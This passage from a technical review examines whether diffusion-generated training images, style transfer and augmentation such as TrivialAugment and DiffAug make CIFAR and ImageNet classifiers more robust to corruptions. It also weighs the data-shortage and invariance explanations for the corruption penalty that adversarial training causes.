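| | ResNeXt-29 | 63.76 → 74.62 | 21.56 → 32.29 | 42.20 → 42.33 | 30.47 → 37.55 |
| | DenseNet-201 | 60.76 → 73.73 | 21.43 → 32.92 | 39.33 → 40.81 | 28.72 → 38.92 |

(C is the mean over the 15 standard corruption types for the WRN-28-4 and over all available types for the other two networks.)

On CIFAR-10, training with generated images raised clean accuracy by 1.20 points and corrupted accuracy by 1.21, so the gap between the two stayed at 23 points. On CIFAR-100, the gap barely changed for two of the three networks and shrank by 2.2 points for the ResNeXt. The generated images improved accuracy overall, but in most cases they helped no more on corrupted images than on clean ones.

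The gains on TinyImageNet are much larger, but they probably come partly from the extra real images in ImageNet, which the diffusion model was trained on. Despite these gains, the drop in accuracy caused by corruptions grew slightly for all three networks.

Each WRN-28-4 result is the best of three runs, selected by the mean of clean and corrupted accuracy. Siedel and colleagues report no standard deviations for these results, so differences of a few tenths of a point between them mean little.

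On CIFAR-10-C-bar, the benchmark of deliberately dissimilar corruptions, generated images raised accuracy by 4.3 points, over three points more than they raised clean accuracy. But random erasing, which blanks out part of each training image, also helped more on CIFAR-10-C-bar than on CIFAR-10-C, raising accuracy by 7.9 points compared with 1.3. The extra gain from generated images didn't carry over to CIFAR-100, where accuracy on C-bar rose by about as much as clean accuracy, or to TinyImageNet, where it rose by less.

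### When a difference and a ratio disagree

Some researchers measure corruption robustness by the ratio C/A instead of the difference A − C. Since C = A − D,

C/A = 1 − D/A

The ratio improves whenever the drop, D, grows by a smaller percentage than A. For the WRN-28-4 on TinyImageNet, generated images raised A by 18% and D by 7%. The ratio therefore rose from 39.8% to 45.6%, which suggests a more robust network, but the drop also grew by 2.7 points, which suggests the opposite.

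A third way to compare the results is by error rate. On CIFAR-10, the generated images removed 22% of the errors on clean pictures but only 4% of those on corrupted pictures, although accuracy rose by the same number of points on both. All three calculations are correct, but the drop is the one that fits the decomposition of P. Someone choosing a classifier for bad weather can use C alone, which rose by 8.8 points on TinyImageNet.

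### What simple augmentation achieves

A gain of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10-C is tiny compared with what cheap image alterations achieve. TrivialAugment alone raised the WRN-28-4 from 71.55% to 87.10%, and clean accuracy from 94.61% to 96.83%. That cut the corruption drop from 23 points to under 10. AugMix did almost as well on corrupted images, with 86.57%. With random erasing and noise added to TrivialAugment, corrupted accuracy reached 91.71%, still without a single generated image. (Siedel and colleagues left out the types of noise that occur in the test.)

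TrivialAugment reached 64.99% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 51.09% for generated images. It also led by 6.2 points on TinyImageNet-C, although the network trained with generated images was 5.4 points more accurate on clean images.

Most of a standard network's accuracy loss on corrupted images is therefore avoidable without a diffusion model, but training on more images of clear, well-lit objects doesn't prevent it. This is expected because EDM learned to imitate CIFAR-10's training images, so its images should contain about as much fog and blur as CIFAR-10 does.

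### Repainting the generated images

Siedel and colleagues wanted to make generated images more useful for training, and suspected that their main weakness was texture. A generated dog may have the right shape but slightly unnatural fur. A network that learns from that fur learns something that isn't true of real dogs. Style transfer replaces a picture's texture with that of another picture, often a painting, and leaves the shapes largely intact.

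The method they used, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), works on the features that a pretrained network (VGG-19) computes from an image. Each feature channel responds to some pattern, and its values across the image have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a content image with features c and a style image with features s, AdaIN computes

AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

The fraction removes the content image's own mean and spread from each channel, and the other terms put in those of the painting. Where in the image a channel is strong or weak stays the same, which is why the shapes survive. A second network, the decoder, turns the features back into a picture. To control the strength, the decoder receives the mixture

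(1 − α) · c + α · AdaIN(c, s)

At α = 1 the image takes on the painting's full style, and at α = 0 the decoder reconstructs the input image. Siedel and colleagues drew the styles from 1,000 paintings. Because VGG-19 works on larger images, they enlarged each image to 224 pixels, applied the style and shrank it again. Setting α to 1 worked best for original images. For generated images, high values of α improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy, so they drew α at random between 0.1 and 1.

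Style transfer was already a known defence against corruptions. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied AdaIN to real photographs, using textures from the same collection of paintings. To their knowledge, Siedel and colleagues were the first to apply it to generated images.

The next table shows what each ingredient contributes to the WRN-28-4. Here, C is the mean over all corruption types, so it differs slightly from the C values above.

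| Other augmentation | Generated images | CIFAR-100: A | C | D | TinyImageNet: A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 77.43 | 48.84 | 28.59 | 61.95 | 24.61 | 37.34 |
| | yes | 80.26 | 51.96 | 28.30 | 73.37 | 33.74 | 39.63 |
| TrivialAugment | no | 81.85 | 65.87 | 15.98 | 67.99 | 39.40 | 28.59 |
| | yes | 82.27 | 67.10 | 15.17 | 73.72 | 45.57 | 28.15 |
| Style transfer | no | 78.94 | 62.27 | 16.67 | 64.21 | 34.82 | 29.39 |
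| | yes | 81.25 | 63.69 | 17.56 | 73.09 | 39.23 | 33.86 |
| Both | no | 82.09 | 70.10 | 11.99 | 68.10 | 44.41 | 23.69 |
| | yes | 82.40 | 71.56 | 10.84 | 73.07 | 48.00 | 25.07 |

Generated images raised both accuracies in every row, but the gains were smaller when training included other augmentation. On CIFAR-100-C, they added 3.1 points by themselves and between 1.2 and 1.5 on top of TrivialAugment, style transfer or both. On TinyImageNet-C, the gain fell from 9.1 points to 3.6 with other augmentation. TrivialAugment and style transfer together cut the CIFAR-100 drop from 28.6 points to 12.0 without generated images, and adding the images changed it by about one point.

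On top of TrivialAugment, style transfer added 4.2 points on CIFAR-100-C without generated images and 4.5 with them, so the effects of style transfer and generated images add up. On TinyImageNet-C, style transfer added 5.0 points without generated images and only 2.4 with them, so the effects overlap. Siedel and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other, which is a stronger claim than the table supports.

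The better evidence comes from a search over what share of the original and generated images to repaint. For both CIFAR datasets, the best results came from repainting a larger share of the generated images. That fits the idea that generated textures are worth replacing, but results varied a good deal between runs, and no experiment checked whether the textures were the problem.

In the search, mixtures with about half generated images (60% on TinyImageNet) also performed best, a smaller share than the 70% or 80% in Wang and colleagues' adversarial training. Even these shares are probably too high, because Siedel and colleagues tuned their settings on a fifth of the training images, which they had held back from the classifier but not from the diffusion model. The generated images therefore resembled the held-back images more than they resemble new ones, which made them look more useful than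 they are.

Repainting might help with fog. AdaIN randomises the mean and spread of features, and fog and low contrast alter the mean and spread of pixel values, so a network trained on repainted images might rely less on these statistics. This is a guess, because Siedel and colleagues publish only averages over the corruption types.

### Better training from images with a worse FID

Repainting also tested Wang and colleagues' claim that a low FID leads to good classifiers. As the share of repainted images rose from none to all, the FID of the generated set rose from 2.52 to 52.03 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.32 to 41.12 on CIFAR-100.

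The classifiers nevertheless improved. When 70% of the CIFAR-100 training images were generated, accuracy on clean images peaked with 40% of the generated images repainted with a painting's texture (an FID of 9.55), and accuracy on corrupted images peaked with 50% repainted (an FID of 13.06). For a TinyImageNet classifier trained only on generated images, accuracy on clean images peaked with 80% repainted (an FID of 28.87), and accuracy on corrupted images was highest with all of them repainted.

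AdaIN was almost certain to raise FID because it replaces the same kind of feature statistics that FID compares. Other strong augmentations would presumably raise FID too, and people don't treat that as a reason to avoid them.

The experiment is compatible with Wang and colleagues' measurements. When they varied the number of denoising steps, a high FID came from blurry or malformed objects. After repainting, it comes from unusual textures on well-formed objects, which are much less harmful. FID can rank the outputs of one generator under different sampling settings, but it fails as a general measure of how useful images are for training. Siedel and colleagues suggest that Gowal and colleagues' coverage and complementarity may be more informative, but didn't test either measure.

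### The record of 93.54% and where it comes from

Siedel and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network was trained with generated images, style transfer, TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise. After 600 epochs, it reached 97.01% accuracy on clean images and 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, a drop of only 3.5 points. The previous leader on RobustBench, NoisyMix, uses no generated images. It combines AugMix and its consistency loss with mixing and noise inside the network.

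| Method, WRN-28-4 | CIFAR-10: A / C | CIFAR-100: A / C | TinyImageNet: A / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyMix, RobustBench entry | 96.73 / 92.78 | 81.16 / 72.06 | – |
| NoisyMix, 600 epochs | 96.86 / 92.80 | 81.77 / 72.78 | 67.82 / 41.31 |
| Siedel and colleagues, 600 epochs | 97.01 / 93.54 | 83.12 / 74.90 | 74.69 / 50.15 |

(On CIFAR-100 the combination also includes noise in the features, and on TinyImageNet it leaves out erasing and noise. The abstract gives 50.86% for TinyImageNet-C.)

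The lead on CIFAR-10 is 0.7 points, and generated images can't account for much of the total. After 300 epochs, TrivialAugment with random erasing and noise reached 91.71%. Adding both generated images and style transfer raised this by 0.7 points to 92.41%, about level with NoisyMix's 92.35% after the same number of epochs. Longer training added another 1.1 points. The nine-point lead on TinyImageNet is more impressive, but NoisyMix didn't have a generator trained on all of ImageNet.

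Combining generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment also improved the robustness to corruptions of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy on TinyImageNet-C was 61.99%, compared with 57.68% for TrivialAugment with erasing and noise. Clean accuracy was 88.5% in both cases.

Adding mixup and CutMix to this mixture lowered corrupted accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 2.5 points on the other two datasets. Style transfer increases the time for one CIFAR-100 epoch from 18 seconds to 48.

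### DiffAug: noise and one step back

A diffusion model can also alter existing training images instead of inventing new ones. Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023), in *DiffAug*, add noise to a training image and remove it again in a single step:

1. Pick a random noise strength σ, anywhere from barely visible to overwhelming.
2. Add Gaussian noise of that strength to the training image x₀, which gives a noisy image x.
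3. Compute x̂ = x + σ² · s(x, σ) and train the classifier on x̂ with the label of x₀.

Here s is the score, which the diffusion model supplies. It points in the direction that increases the noisy image's probability fastest. The estimate x̂ of the clean image is the same one the model makes at each step of generation, so it gets blurrier as the noise gets stronger. After very strong noise, it may show something else, such as a building instead of a dog.

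The classifier's total loss is the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on x̂. Wrong labels do surprisingly little damage. Sastry and colleagues suggest this is because images whose labels no longer fit are also visibly poor, so the network can learn to be less confident about poor images without becoming less confident about good ones. With many denoising steps, the altered dog could become a sharp picture of a building still labelled "dog", with no visible flaws to indicate that the label was wrong. The researchers therefore stop after one step, which also makes the method fast enough to run during training.

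DiffAug was tested on ImageNet with a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in per cent at the highest of the five corruption severities, without and with DiffAug.

| Classifier | A | C at severity 5 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.15 → 75.95 | 17.87 → 20.87 | 58.28 → 55.08 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.53 → 77.34 | 26.72 → 29.47 | 50.81 → 47.87 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 76.65 → 76.51 | 31.93 → 33.78 | 44.72 → 42.73 |
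| ResNet-50 with both | 75.81 → 75.66 | 39.52 → 41.24 | 36.29 → 34.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.71 → 83.59 | 50.75 → 52.78 | 32.96 → 30.81 |

With DiffAug, clean accuracy fell slightly and corrupted accuracy rose by two or three points, so the entire gain came from a smaller drop between clean and corrupted images. Whole generated images had the reverse effect on CIFAR-10. Extra training doesn't seem to explain the gain, since ten more epochs of AugMix without DiffAug changed little.

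Blur improved most, by 4.9 points on average, followed by noise with 2.5, weather with 1.0 and the digital corruptions with 0.8. Blur probably gained most because one-step estimates are themselves blurry, and Mintun and colleagues found that augmentations help most on corruptions they resemble. Contrast improved more than the digital average, from 9.6% to 15.0% with DeepAugment and from 25.6% to 31.1% with DeepAugment and AugMix combined, though hardly at all for the transformer. In the first two cases, a diffusion model helped on a corruption that adversarial training makes worse. Sastry and colleagues didn't combine DiffAug with adversarial training, so it is unknown whether the gain would remain if the two were combined.

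DiffAug can also help at test time. Averaging the predictions for several noised and denoised copies of each test image raised the score of the plain ResNet-50 trained with DiffAug from 20.9% to 32.2%. It also lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and takes half a second of computing per image.

### ImageNet classifiers trained on generated photographs

Earlier ImageNet studies mostly used Stable Diffusion, a generator that turns a written description into a picture and that learned from a huge collection of captioned images from the web. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, used it to make 1.3 million images, as many as ImageNet has for training. They tested classifiers on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

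| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) | Reported effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 20.5 | – |
| Generated | 3.3 | 25.5 |
| Real and generated | 21.75 | 1.3 |

Adding generated images gained 1.25 points. Part of this small gain may come from longer training, because the mixed set was twice as large and the network therefore trained for twice as many steps over the same 40 epochs.

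Effective robustness is misleading in the middle row, where a classifier that is wrong on 97% of corrupted images gets by far the best score. The line fitted to standard networks must have predicted an accuracy of 3.3 − 25.5 = −22.2%, which is impossible. Bansal and Grover's classifiers trained only on generated images had a clean accuracy of about 30%, and a straight line fitted to much more accurate networks doesn't hold at accuracies that low.

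The same images helped a great deal on some other kinds of shift. A ResNeXt-50's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 40.1% on sketches of ImageNet objects and from 42.2% to 56.2% on paintings and other renditions, with no change on ImageNet itself. The prompts given to Stable Diffusion explain much of this, because several of their 80 templates asked for a sketch, a painting or a cartoon. On two sets of ordinary photographs taken under new conditions, accuracy fell by one or two points. Gains on sketches are therefore not evidence that a network will also improve on corruptions such as fog. Taori and colleagues had also found that networks robust to synthetic corruptions weren't generally more robust to natural shifts.

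Bansal and Grover then trained Stable Diffusion further on ImageNet to make its images closer to the real ones. Training on the new images alone gave higher ImageNet accuracy than training on the earlier ones alone (38.1% against 32.4%). When mixed with real images, however, the new images kept almost none of the earlier ones' benefit under distribution shift. Accuracy on sketches was 28.2% instead of 40.1%, and on renditions it was 41.5%, slightly below that of the network trained without generated images. A generator that closely imitates the training set helps little under unfamiliar conditions, and every CIFAR-10 generator used in adversarial training is of that kind.

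*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) tested networks trained only on generated images against ten corruptions, five from ImageNet-C and five from a related benchmark that accounts for scene depth. It scored robustness by the ratio C/A.

| Network | Training images | A | C | D | C/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | real | 80.12 | 52.96 | 27.16 | 66.1 |
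| ResNet-50 | generated | 42.89 | 14.37 | 28.52 | 33.5 |
| ViT-B | real | 76.78 | 53.55 | 23.23 | 69.7 |
| ViT-B | generated | 50.96 | 25.37 | 25.59 | 49.8 |
| MoCo v3 | real | 76.66 | 54.28 | 22.38 | 70.8 |
| SynCLR | generated | 80.46 | 49.88 | 30.58 | 62.0 |

The ResNet-50 trained on generated images is half as robust as the one trained on real images when measured by the ratio, but almost equally robust when measured by the difference. The ratio is more accurate here, because losing 28 points from a clean accuracy of 43% is worse than losing 27 points from 80%.

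The last two rows avoid the problem because MoCo v3 and SynCLR both learn features without class labels, and Singh and colleagues trained a final layer on real ImageNet images for each. SynCLR, which learned its features from 600 million generated images, is 3.8 points better than MoCo v3 on clean images and 4.4 points worse on corrupted ones. It is 14 points worse on shot noise, 12 on JPEG compression and 11 on motion blur, but 1.8 points better on fog.

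Singh and colleagues think that real photographs already contain noise, blur and compression, so a network trained on them learns to handle these flaws, while generated images are too clean. The results on noise and compression fit this explanation well. It may also explain why mixing generated images with real ones is safer than replacing the real ones. They compared CLIP models (which learn from images with captions) trained on equally large sets of 64 million and 371 million images. The ratio was 46% and 52% for mixed sets, 44% and 52% for real images alone, and 29% and 31% for generated images alone.

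The prompts also matter. A ViT-B trained on 16 million images generated from bare class names had a ratio of 42%. With the 80 templates that Bansal and Grover used, which include requests for blurry, pixelated and dark photos, the ratio was 54% and clean accuracy was four points higher. Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied images. Some of it may come from the deliberately low-quality images, but they didn't test those separately.

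More recently, *CNS-Bench* (2025) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of real and generated images. Accuracy improved on a set of real images with shifted conditions and did not drop significantly on ImageNet, but the experiment did not test the fine-tuned network on ImageNet-C.

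## Which part of the corruption penalty more images can remove

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, generated images raise a standard network's accuracy about as much on corrupted images as on clean ones. They reduce the corruption penalty only if they help an adversarially trained network more than a standard one, and whether they do depends on why adversarial training lowers accuracy.

The corruption penalty may come from a shortage of examples. If adversarial training needs more images than CIFAR-10 has, adding some should restore clean accuracy and raise corrupted accuracy with it. The penalty may instead come from the invariance that adversarial training requires, since the network has to ignore every change of up to 8/255. Generated images look like clear training images and don't change that requirement, so in that case the network should stay sensitive to fog and low contrast.

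Both explanations can be true because the penalty has two parts. A shortage of training images mainly explains the lost accuracy on clean images, while invariance mainly explains the larger drop in accuracy when images are corrupted.

### Why robust training needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the toy problem that Carmon and colleagues later extended to unlabelled images. Each example is yμ plus Gaussian noise, where y is the class (+1 or −1), μ is an unknown list of d numbers, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to d^¼. A single example is then enough for 99% accuracy on unattacked data. If an attacker can change every number by ε, on the order of ε²√d examples are enough.

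They also proved that no training method can do much better. After n examples, the entries of the best estimate of μ have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), or about √n/σ when n is small. The attacker subtracts this estimate from examples of class +1 and adds it to examples of class −1. Judging by the n training examples, both classes are now centred on zero, so every classifier is reduced to guessing. The attack is allowed if no entry of the estimate exceeds ε. The largest of d random entries is about √(2 log d) times the typical size, so the attack works as long as

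n < ε²σ² / (2 log d)

Since σ² is proportional to √d, this matches the ε²√d above except for the logarithm.

How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second toy problem, every number is +1 or −1, and rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is again enough. Rounding filters helped on the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a wide network under attack correctly classified almost all of its training images but only 47% of the test images, which looks like a shortage of examples.

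### Why a shortage also lowers clean accuracy

The theorem is about accuracy under attack and doesn't explain why clean accuracy falls. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how clean accuracy can fall even when every added example is correct.

Suppose the true rule multiplies three features by the weights (1, 0, 1) and adds the results. A model is trained on one example, (0, 0, 1), using the smallest weights that fit it, which are (0, 0, 1). If the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0) is added, the smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right, is now wrong. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances λ₁ and λ₂, the average squared error changes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 7, it doubles from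 1 to 2. A third example, (0, 1, 0), would determine all the weights and reduce the error to zero.

Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples (the attacked images), so it may do the same kind of damage while data are scarce. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that unlabelled data can remove the damage under these assumptions:

1. The true rule is linear, and the labels contain no errors.
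2. The permitted alterations never change the correct answer.
3. The model fits all labelled examples exactly and gives the same answer for every permitted alteration of an input.
4. Unlimited unlabelled examples are available from the same distribution as the test data.
5. Among the models that meet these conditions, training picks the one whose predictions on the unlabelled examples are closest to those of a standard model.

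The resulting model's clean error is no higher than the standard model's, and its error under attack equals its clean error. The method is a linear version of the one Carmon and colleagues use, in which a standard classifier labels the extra images.

Real networks violate several of these assumptions, but an experiment on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10 networks gave similar results. Adding Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels from the standard classifier, shrank the gap in clean accuracy between standard and plain adversarial training from 7.9 points (95.2% against 87.3%) to 4.6 (96.4% against 91.8%). A method that used the same images without those labels reached only 83.2%, so more images alone aren't enough to narrow the gap.

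The argument that generated images reduce the penalty builds on these results, but it also assumes that generated images can replace the missing real ones and that accuracy on corrupted images rises with clean accuracy. The second assumption is well supported on average. In Li and colleagues' collection of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy explains 98% of the variation in mean accuracy on corrupted images.

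Researchers disagree about whether any amount of data could close the gap. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that robustness and clean accuracy conflict in another simple problem, and argued that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features. Raghunathan and colleagues reply that people classify images accurately with or without imperceptible changes, so a classifier that is both robust and accurate must exist. They also found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks with more labelled images.

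Their reply is convincing for small changes but less convincing at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images that no longer clearly showed their class. Assumption 2 fails for those images, and more data might not help.

### How a generator helps without new real images

It seems odd that a generator trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images could make up for a shortage of images, and in Schmidt and colleagues' toy problem, a generator fitted to the available examples can't. Their lower bound covers every method that turns n examples into a classifier, including one that fits a generator to the examples and trains on its output. If the generator centres its classes on the estimated μ, averaging any number of its samples only recovers that estimate.

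However, the bound limits the best possible method, and ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 probably falls far short of it. The network in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment learned to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. Another method could learn more from the same 50,000 images, and training a diffusion model on them first seems to do so.

In the linear theorem, the robust model and the standard model both fit every labelled example exactly, so they already agree on the training images. Assumption 5 would therefore have no effect if the generated images were copies of those images. This suggests that a generated image is useful only if it differs from the training images in a way that real images also do. The generator has to interpolate correctly between its training images, and the classifier then learns from the results.

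Several results support this account. The images from Gowal and colleagues' best generator also covered the test set best. Huang and colleagues raised clean accuracy by using a diffusion model's internal features, without any generated images, so what the model has learned is useful in itself. Li and colleagues found that extra real images had no clear advantage over generated ones for accuracy under attack on shifted images.

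This account also implies a limit, since the generator has few foggy images to learn from.

### The demand for invariance

The invariance explanation has three premises:

1. Adversarial training punishes a network for relying on patterns that a change of 8/255 could erase, so it learns to rely on stronger ones.
2. Fog and low contrast weaken the stronger patterns too.
3. Generated images show clear objects, and the attack limit stays the same.

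If all three hold, a network trained with generated images ignores the same weak patterns as before and still does badly in fog.

A simple filter shows how this could work. Schmidt and colleagues mention that networks adversarially trained on MNIST learn filters that ignore small pixel values. Suppose a filter passes only brightness differences above 8/255. An edge with a difference of 24/255 gets through in a clear image. At a quarter of the contrast, the difference falls to 6/255 and the filter removes the edge. Training on another million clear images creates no pressure to lower the threshold. CIFAR-10 networks probably learn more complex filters, since adding threshold filters by hand didn't help there.

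The best evidence for the explanation comes from methods that don't use attacks. Kireev and colleagues also trained networks with Gaussian noise and with gradient regularisation, which penalises the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the image. Both methods lowered accuracy on fog and contrast, as adversarial training did. Neither method searches for worst-case changes, so the extra data needed for worst-case training can't be the only cause of the drop.

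Sensitivity to fog could, however, result from a shortage of data. In another of Raghunathan and colleagues' examples, the true function is a staircase and the model is a smooth curve. With few training points, standard training produces a nearly straight line that fits well overall. Forcing the curve to stay flat around each training point makes it follow the individual steps but distorts its overall shape. The curve then gets the high frequencies right and the low ones wrong, which Raghunathan and colleagues compare to Yin and colleagues' results on adversarial training. More training points reduce the distortion. If image classifiers behave like this, generated images could make them less sensitive to fog.

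There are two reasons to doubt this. First, errors in the curve's overall shape lower accuracy on ordinary test points, so similar errors in a classifier should lower its clean accuracy. But Kireev and colleagues' network lost far more accuracy on fog than on clean images, even at a small training radius. Second, the new points repair the curve because they lie where it was wrong, whereas generated images contain little fog. Neither reason is decisive, and only a test on foggy images could settle the question.

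### What each explanation predicts

If a shortage of examples limits adversarially trained networks, generated images should raise their clean accuracy much more than that of standard networks. Accuracy on each corruption type, including fog, should rise by about as much as clean accuracy, so the average drop D should stay about the same.

The invariance explanation makes no firm prediction about clean accuracy, except in Tsipras and colleagues' version, where some gap always remains. Both explanations predict little change in the average D, so measuring it can't distinguish them. The invariance explanation also predicts that the large drops on fog and contrast remain. Only the staircase version of the shortage explanation predicts that they shrink.

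The next table gives the change, in points, after adding images to standard ("std") and adversarial ("adv") training. The clean gap is A_std − A_adv, and a negative change means the gap shrank.

| Added images | A, std | A, adv | Clean gap | C, std | C, adv | D, std | D, adv | Fog and contrast, adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500,000 real, plain adversarial training | +1.2 | +4.5 | −3.3 | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |
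| CIFAR-10, 500,000 real, TRADES | +1.2 | +5.7 | −4.5 | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| CIFAR-10, 100 million DDPM | not measured | +3.5 | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| CIFAR-10, 1 million EDM | +1.2 | +6.6 | −5.4 | +1.2 | not measured | 0.0 | not measured | not measured |
| CIFAR-100, 1 million EDM | +2.8 | +9.4 | −6.5 | +3.0 | not measured | −0.2 | not measured | not measured |
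| TinyImageNet, 1 million EDM, generator trained on ImageNet | +11.4 | +13.6 | −2.2 | +8.8 | not measured | +2.7 | not measured | not measured |
| ImageNet, 4 million LightningDiT | not measured | +2.5 | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured |

(The first two rows come from Raghunathan and colleagues. In the EDM rows, the standard results are Siedel and colleagues' for a WRN-28-4. The adversarial results are from Wang and colleagues, for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet row is Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B.)

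The clean gap shrank in all five rows where it can be calculated, as the shortage explanation predicts. Only the two rows with real images compare networks of the same architecture. In the EDM rows, the standard network is narrower than the adversarially trained one, so the changes in the gap are rough estimates.

The full difference of differences, P_g − P_0, can't be calculated for any row because nobody has published the corrupted accuracy of a suitable pair of adversarially trained networks. But the table shows how large an increase in D would cancel the gain. With a million EDM images on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network gained 6.6 points on clean images, and the standard network gained 1.2 on corrupted ones. The penalty therefore shrank unless the adversarially trained network's D grew by more than 5.4 points.

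Such a large increase seems unlikely, because the average drop under shift barely changed when Gowal and colleagues added 100 million DDPM images. Their network's gains on corruptions and natural shifts add up to 7.4 points. If a standard network would gain 1.2 points on corruptions, as Siedel and colleagues' did, the penalty shrank as long as the gain on natural shifts was below 6.2 points, which is almost twice the gain on clean images. If the gain on natural shifts was between 3.5 and 4.5 points, the average penalty fell by roughly two or three points.

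Even closing the clean gap completely would leave most of the fog penalty unless the drop on fog also shrank. That drop caused most of the loss on fog in tests by Rusak and colleagues and by Kireev and colleagues.

Li and colleagues' regressions give some indirect evidence about individual corruption types. They measured how much of the variation in accuracy between networks clean accuracy explains:

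| Corruption | Standard networks (%) | Adversarially trained networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 49 | 100 |
| Pixelation | 38 | 100 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 32 | 96 |
| Snow | 93 | 96 |
| Brightness | 99 | 96 |
| Fog | 95 | 88 |
| Contrast | 86 | 70 |

Adversarial training makes clean accuracy a better predictor of accuracy under most corruptions, but a worse one under fog and contrast. This fits the invariance explanation, because something besides clean accuracy seems to matter more for those two after adversarial training. The evidence is weak, though. The values for standard networks come from an earlier paper that transformed the accuracies before fitting the line. The percentage of explained variation also doesn't show how much accuracy in fog a network gains for each point of clean accuracy.

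### What else differs between the networks

Outside data can create or hide an effect if only one network benefits. On TinyImageNet, the clean gap shrank by about two points when both networks used images from the generator trained on ImageNet. If only the adversarially trained network had switched to images from the generator trained only on TinyImageNet, the gap would have appeared to widen by more than nine points.

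Early stopping changes the baseline against which the benefit of generated images is measured. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a million generated images added 9.0 points of robust accuracy when both networks stopped at their best epoch, but 18.2 when both trained to the end. Early stopping probably matters less for clean accuracy, which Huang and colleagues describe as stable during robust overfitting. It is unclear how accuracy on corrupted images changes during this overfitting, so a test should report it for both the best and the last epoch.

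The effect of longer training is harder to separate from that of the images, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments longer training helped only the networks that used generated images. Training both networks for the same number of epochs can therefore put the one without generated images at a disadvantage. It would be fairer to train each for the number of epochs that suits it best, and to report a comparison at equal epochs as well.

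Weight averaging has a similar problem because it works better without robust overfitting, which generated images prevent. Even if all four networks in a difference of differences use it, part of the measured gain may come from averaging working better.

Larger networks also gain more from extra data. In earlier results listed by Gowal and colleagues, extra real images raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-34-20 from 85.64% to 89.48% and that of the larger WRN-70-16 from 85.29% to 91.10%. The larger network went from slightly less accurate than the smaller one to 1.6 points more accurate. A result for one network size may therefore not hold for another, and comparing a small network trained without generated images to a large one trained with them mixes the effect of the images with the effect of network size.

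The last confounder is the TRADES weight β, because lowering it also raises clean accuracy. A paper that adds images and lowers β together could wrongly credit the images with all of the improvement. Holding β fixed avoids this, but the best value may change with more images. Training each network at several values of β and comparing corrupted accuracy at equal robust accuracy would deal with both problems.
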